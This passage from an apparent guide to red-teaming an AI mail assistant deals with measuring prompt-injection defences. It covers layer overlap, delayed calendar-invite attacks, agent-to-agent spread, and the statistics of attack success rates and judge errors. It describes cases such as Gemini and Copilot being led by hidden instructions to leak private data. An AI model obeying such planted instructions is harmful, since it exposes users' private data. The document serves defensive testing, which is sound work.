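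To measure the overlap, the tester sets the layers to record their decisions without blocking anything and sends the same attacks through all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each layer misses 100. If the layers were independent, about 10 attacks would pass the first two layers and 1 would pass all three. If 60 pass the first two and 40 pass all three, the combined miss rate is 4%, which is 40 times the 0.1% expected from independent layers. It is useful to report the count for each pair of layers as well, because detecting an overlap between two layers takes far fewer attacks than detecting one across all three. When one layer changes the text that the next one receives, the tester has to run them in order.

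A mixture of easy and hard attacks can make the layers' failures overlap even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of the attacks in a set are easy, and each of three layers stops all the easy attacks and half of the hard ones. Each layer then stops 90% overall, but 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5% of attacks pass all three. An attacker who uses only hard attacks succeeds 12.5% of the time, which is worse than the 10% that looked like the upper limit. Results for each technique are therefore more useful than one average.

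Layers that share training data or a model are especially likely to miss the same attacks. Ravia writes that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, so two classifiers may well have learned from the same examples. Different models can share weaknesses too. In tests by Jain and colleagues, attack sequences that had succeeded against one model succeeded against a different one far more often than first attempts did overall. A sequence can contain several attempts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to assume that models fail independently.

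Testers who need attacks for such a measurement can use the collection from LLMail-Inject, a public contest described by Microsoft in which more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts. They should first check whether any layer was trained on those prompts.

Even a careful measurement covers only a fixed set of attacks. Aim's researchers defeated one of Copilot's layers, saw what blocked them next and worked on that, rather than sending random emails in the hope that one would pass every layer. Against such an attacker, each extra layer adds work but doesn't divide the chance of success by ten. The tester should therefore also record how many hours or queries the attacker needed to get past each layer, and whether the system's responses revealed which layer had stopped an attempt.

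### Delayed effects

An attack can pause for minutes or months anywhere that information is stored along its path. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an invitation whose hidden instructions had no effect until the user asked Google's assistant Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' configurations, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

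Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that, in the ReLeak route that used generated documents, Microsoft's background software could also send the data after the chat had ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* puts the delay in Cato's tests at one to eight minutes.

The tester notes beside each store on the graph how long it keeps information and what makes the system read it again. The test has to run until the system rereads the store, unless the tester triggers the reread sooner by running the overnight job early or moving a test meeting to today. The server that receives canaries should stay on for weeks, which costs almost nothing.

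Some attack paths form loops. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that begins in one layer of a system and spreads to others through the system's own connections, and their model includes the new data that a system's actions create. The mail assistant has such a loop if the company fine-tunes it every few months on recent mail, because replies it wrote under an attacker's influence can become training examples for the next version. The tester can plant an email containing a harmless, unusual phrase, then check whether the phrase appears in a reply and later in the next training set.

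### Messages between agents

The mail assistant sends messages to colleagues without asking, so a hijacked assistant could email instructions to other employees' assistants, which breaks the assumption that internal mail is safe. Microsoft warns that these messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from a colleague's real account.

Whether such an attack spreads depends on how many new assistants each hijacked one hijacks in turn. Call this number *R*. If a hijacked assistant writes to *m* colleagues, a share *r* of their assistants read the message and a share *f* of those obey it, then

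*R* = *m* × *r* × *f*.

If an assistant sends 20 messages, and recipients read 30% of them and obey 10% of those they read, *R* is 0.6. The attack then dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 assistants, including the first. With 50 messages, *R* is 1.5 and the attack keeps growing until few new victims remain. A firm limit of 30 recipients per assistant would lower *R* to 0.9 without improving the model, provided the limit covers the whole time until someone stops the assistant.

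To measure these numbers, the tester sets up perhaps 60 accounts on an isolated mail server and plants an instruction to pass on a harmless marker. The tester should count each round separately. The rate may rise after the first round because internal mail passes through fewer filters, or fall because each assistant rewords the instruction and may spoil it.

There is less published evidence on spread than on leaks. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists worm-like spread among the four ways to abuse ZombieAgent but doesn't give the number of inboxes it reached. In AISI's hacking exercise, later agents used what an earlier one had left online, so instructions can pass between agents that never exchange a message. A tester who wants independent results therefore has to clear all shared storage between runs.

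### Paths that nobody owns

Finally, the tester puts the highest-ranked paths in a matrix and writes in each cell who tests that part. The matrix for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Path | Harm | Ease | Instructions get in | Assistant reaches the data | Data gets out | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, contract, image in the answer | High | High | AI team | Document team | Web team | Nobody |
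| Email, contract, guest on a calendar invitation | High | High | AI team | Document team | Nobody | Nobody |
| Calendar invitation, private meetings, new event | Medium | High | Nobody | Calendar team | Nobody | Nobody |
| Email, contract, saved file that other software opens | High | Medium | AI team | Document team | Nobody | Nobody |
| Email, colleague's assistant, payroll folder | High | Low | Nobody | HR | Mail team | Nobody |

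The calendar team checks who can see a meeting but doesn't consider that someone could send a contract in an invitation, and the mail team checks for leaks but doesn't check invitations. Every part in the top row has a tester, but nobody tests the whole path because each team tests only its own component. EchoLeak crossed a similar boundary between components. Whoever maintained the Teams preview service probably had no reason to think about which image sites Copilot's page trusted.

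Each row needs one named person who runs the whole path and can get help from every team along it. When something changes, such as the web team approving a new image site, the columns show which paths to run again. If a blank cell concerns software that the provider controls, the company can ask the provider for its test results and should treat that exit as open until it gets them.

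## Working out what a test result shows

If the company that runs the mail assistant asks its model provider for test results, it will probably get an attack success rate. Suppose the provider reports that 3% of attacks succeeded, and a competitor reports 6% for its own model. The competitor's model could still be safer if the competitor's testers tried harder attacks, made more attempts or counted milder replies as successes.

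### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. Three choices determine what it estimates. The success rule defines which replies count as a win for the attacker. The distribution of goals describes what the attacker wants and how often each goal comes up. The attack conditions cover everything else, such as the attacker's access, tools and number of attempts.

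Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be misleading, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mistake in published jailbreak studies. In one study, a new method that varied the settings for choosing tokens had an 89% success rate on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a gradient search. But the new method got 392 replies for each goal and needed only one success, while the gradient search got a single reply. Even an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

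To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 replies to each request at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, about 20% of individual replies succeeded, and this rate changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature.

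The two rates can diverge because an average does not show how the successes are distributed. Higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests, which helps an attacker who can keep trying.

The team also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter chat model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who announces a new jailbreak should show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model might refuse the same request all 50 times, but results from different numbers of tries are hard to compare on any model.

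Those 160 requests came from the earlier comparison and were written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks how paid subscriptions on adult websites work, which is widely known. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on requests like these is therefore poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

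The mail assistant's company therefore can't conclude much from the 3% and the 6%. It would learn more by trying the same goals on both models, with the same number of attempts, and having people check some of the replies from each.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge catches 18 of the 20 successes and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 failures. The tester therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

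A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and statisticians have used it since the 1970s for imperfect screening tests. The error rates come from a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction assumes that the people's labels are right and that the judge errs as often on the test replies as on the sample. It also requires a judge that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

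When successes are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the tester estimates the false-alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate drops from 2% to 0.8%. At 4%, it rises to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty, which in this example produces a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 5.6% if people have labelled 100 successes and 200 failures. It would be simpler to have someone read all 67 flagged replies to confirm the 18 real successes, then read a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

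Real judges can be much worse than this one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for judging jailbreaks caught 97% of the successful ones, but about one in six of its flags was false. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks.

Automated judges may also do worse on replies to attacks than on the replies that researchers used to validate the judges. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies to attacks that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Because nobody labelled the unflagged replies, this sample can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

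Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a goal is impossible to achieve and the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes. If the tester makes 50 attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A tester who counts a goal as achieved after any flagged reply could report success on nearly every goal even if none was achieved.

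Comparing two models with the same judge can still be unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successes on the second. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order (64% against 36%).

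Correcting both models' rates with the judge's error rates on only one of them can cause the same reversal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with exam questions instead of attacks. In one subject, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. People therefore need to label a sample of replies from each model.

Even a perfect judge would need a definition of success, and people disagree about that. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models had made problems in adversarial machine learning less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. In earlier research on image classifiers, an attack typically succeeded if a change too small to matter to a person made the program give the wrong label, so researchers could set a numerical limit on the change and check the label. An attacker can send a language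 model any text, and there is no single correct way to decide whether a reply is harmful. For example, the people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count instructions for a harmful activity as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. A team concerned with practical danger might count the same reply as a failed attack.

Success is easier to define when a canary can prove it. Testers should choose failures that a canary can prove where they can, and use judge models only for failures that need interpretation, such as threats and bad advice.

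### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the company sends the assistant 300 malicious emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 independent failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

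This offers only limited reassurance, because an attacker who also sends 300 emails would probably succeed at least once if the success rate were just below 1%.

The bound also gets weaker if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the tester wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, and each wording either always works or never does. The test then contains only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%. A judge that misses successes weakens the bound too. For 300 independent attempts, the bound rises to 1.1% if the judge catches 90% of successes, and to about 17% if it catches 6%.

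The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If all 300 emails were in English and came from a fixed list, the result is no evidence of how the system handles calendar invitations or an attacker who adapts, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study did.

### Thousands of attacks, but how many techniques?

Vendors may also advertise how many successful attacks they have found and used to train their defences. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection leads to a stronger defence. Two attacking models trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, wrote injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent in 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and found 4,282.

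The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack in 40 AgentDojo tasks. The most effective kind of attack succeeded in 19 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the other copy.

The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model imitates recordings of correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most effective attack succeeded. The last column covers a third collection, which came from an attacking model that He and colleagues built.

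| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The Llama comparisons also don't test the effect of collection size very well, because PISmith found only slightly more attacks on that model than RL-Hammer did (1,783 versus 1,671).

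He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked in them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The test, which they call a stress test, therefore shows how well each defence protects known weak spots, and 19 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. The gap between 19 and 11 isn't conclusive either. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and had faced separate random samples of tasks, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. They faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be a better check. The study is decent evidence that PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks brought no large benefit, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

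The likely explanation is repetition. Rewarding an attacking model for each success does little to steer it away from a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacking model could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

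He and colleagues tried to measure the variety of techniques directly. One model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, and a program condensed these descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE's attacking model, which gets an extra reward for using new techniques, reached about 0.6. Nobody has compared the ratings with human judgements, and the team doesn't claim that narrow coverage fully explains the weaker defences.

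PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, and it gave the best defence. So a large collection isn't a bad sign, but its size doesn't measure how many different things the testers tried.

To measure coverage within one attack surface, a tester can draw a grid with a row for each technique and a column for each goal, and enter the number of attempts and successes in each cell. For the mail assistant's inbox, 34 techniques (the number on Damianakis and Psounis's list) and 10 goals make 340 cells. If 300 test emails all fall into 12 of these cells, the other 328 remain untested. Within a cell, 20 failed attempts are stronger evidence that the system resists the attack than one failed attempt.

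The grid can't include techniques that nobody has thought of, but the tester can use the successful attacks to estimate the chance that the next success will use a new technique. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised the method, which divides the number of techniques that appeared in exactly one successful attack by the total number of successful attacks. If there are 12 such techniques among 200 successes, the chance is about 6%. The estimate applies only if the same attackers continue in the same way, but a high figure is a good reason to extend the test.

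### Whether red teaming can assess safety

Some researchers have wider doubts about red teaming as evidence of safety. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises and a large body of research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what testers should publish. Some testers who were short of time kept trying to produce the same kind of harm because it was easy. The organisers of half the exercises published no examples of the failures they had found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

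The later criticisms are more technical. Red-teaming results are hard to turn into comparable safety scores if success has no agreed definition, judges make large errors, and studies count attempts differently.

Red teaming can still find faults. One email that reliably makes the mail assistant leak a contract proves that the assistant has a flaw, however many other emails would fail. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot even though the researchers who found it never published a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude this use of red teaming from their criticism, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

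The critics are right that a failed search for faults is weak evidence of safety, and a long list of faults can't show how many remain. But red teaming can still help a company assess safety against a particular kind of attacker. If two skilled testers with full knowledge of the filters spend three days trying to steal a contract and fail, the company has learned something about attackers with similar skill and time. If it repeats a test after a repair, with the same goals, the same budget and an adaptive attacker, it can also learn whether the repair helped. The company can act on these results without knowing whether the system is safe in general.

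### What a test report should contain

Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning and reporting a test, from which version of the model is tested to who is responsible for repairs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* says researchers should also publish their judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers of a defence ask how many distinct techniques the test covered, how the agent held up against hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its ordinary work. A report gives the reader enough to judge the result if it covers the following points.

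| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| System | The model version, system prompt, filters, tools and permissions, and the dates of the test |
| Attacker | The access and knowledge the testers had, and what they could see after each attempt |
| Goals | What the attacks tried to achieve, and how the testers chose these goals |
| Success rule | What counted as a success, with a borderline example, and whether the rate is for replies, attacks or goals |
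| Attempts | The number for each goal, the number of different wordings, and the rule for stopping |
| Judge | Who or what decided, with detection and false-alarm rates for each model in a comparison |
| Results | The counts behind every percentage, the uncertainty, the techniques covered, and the share of ordinary tasks completed |
| Testers | Their skills, time and budget, and any interest in the outcome |
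| Repairs | What the developers changed, and the results of any retest |
| Gaps | The surfaces, languages and techniques nobody tested, and any details left out of the report, with the reason |

For the mail assistant's inbox, the summary might state that two outside testers and an attacking model spent four days sending emails to a copy of the product with all its filters on. They had ten goals, could send up to 200 emails for each, and could read the assistant's replies. They achieved two of the goals, one after 5 emails and the other after 131, and a canary in the outgoing mail confirmed both. The emails used 22 of the 34 techniques on the list. Nobody tested attachments, and every email was in English.
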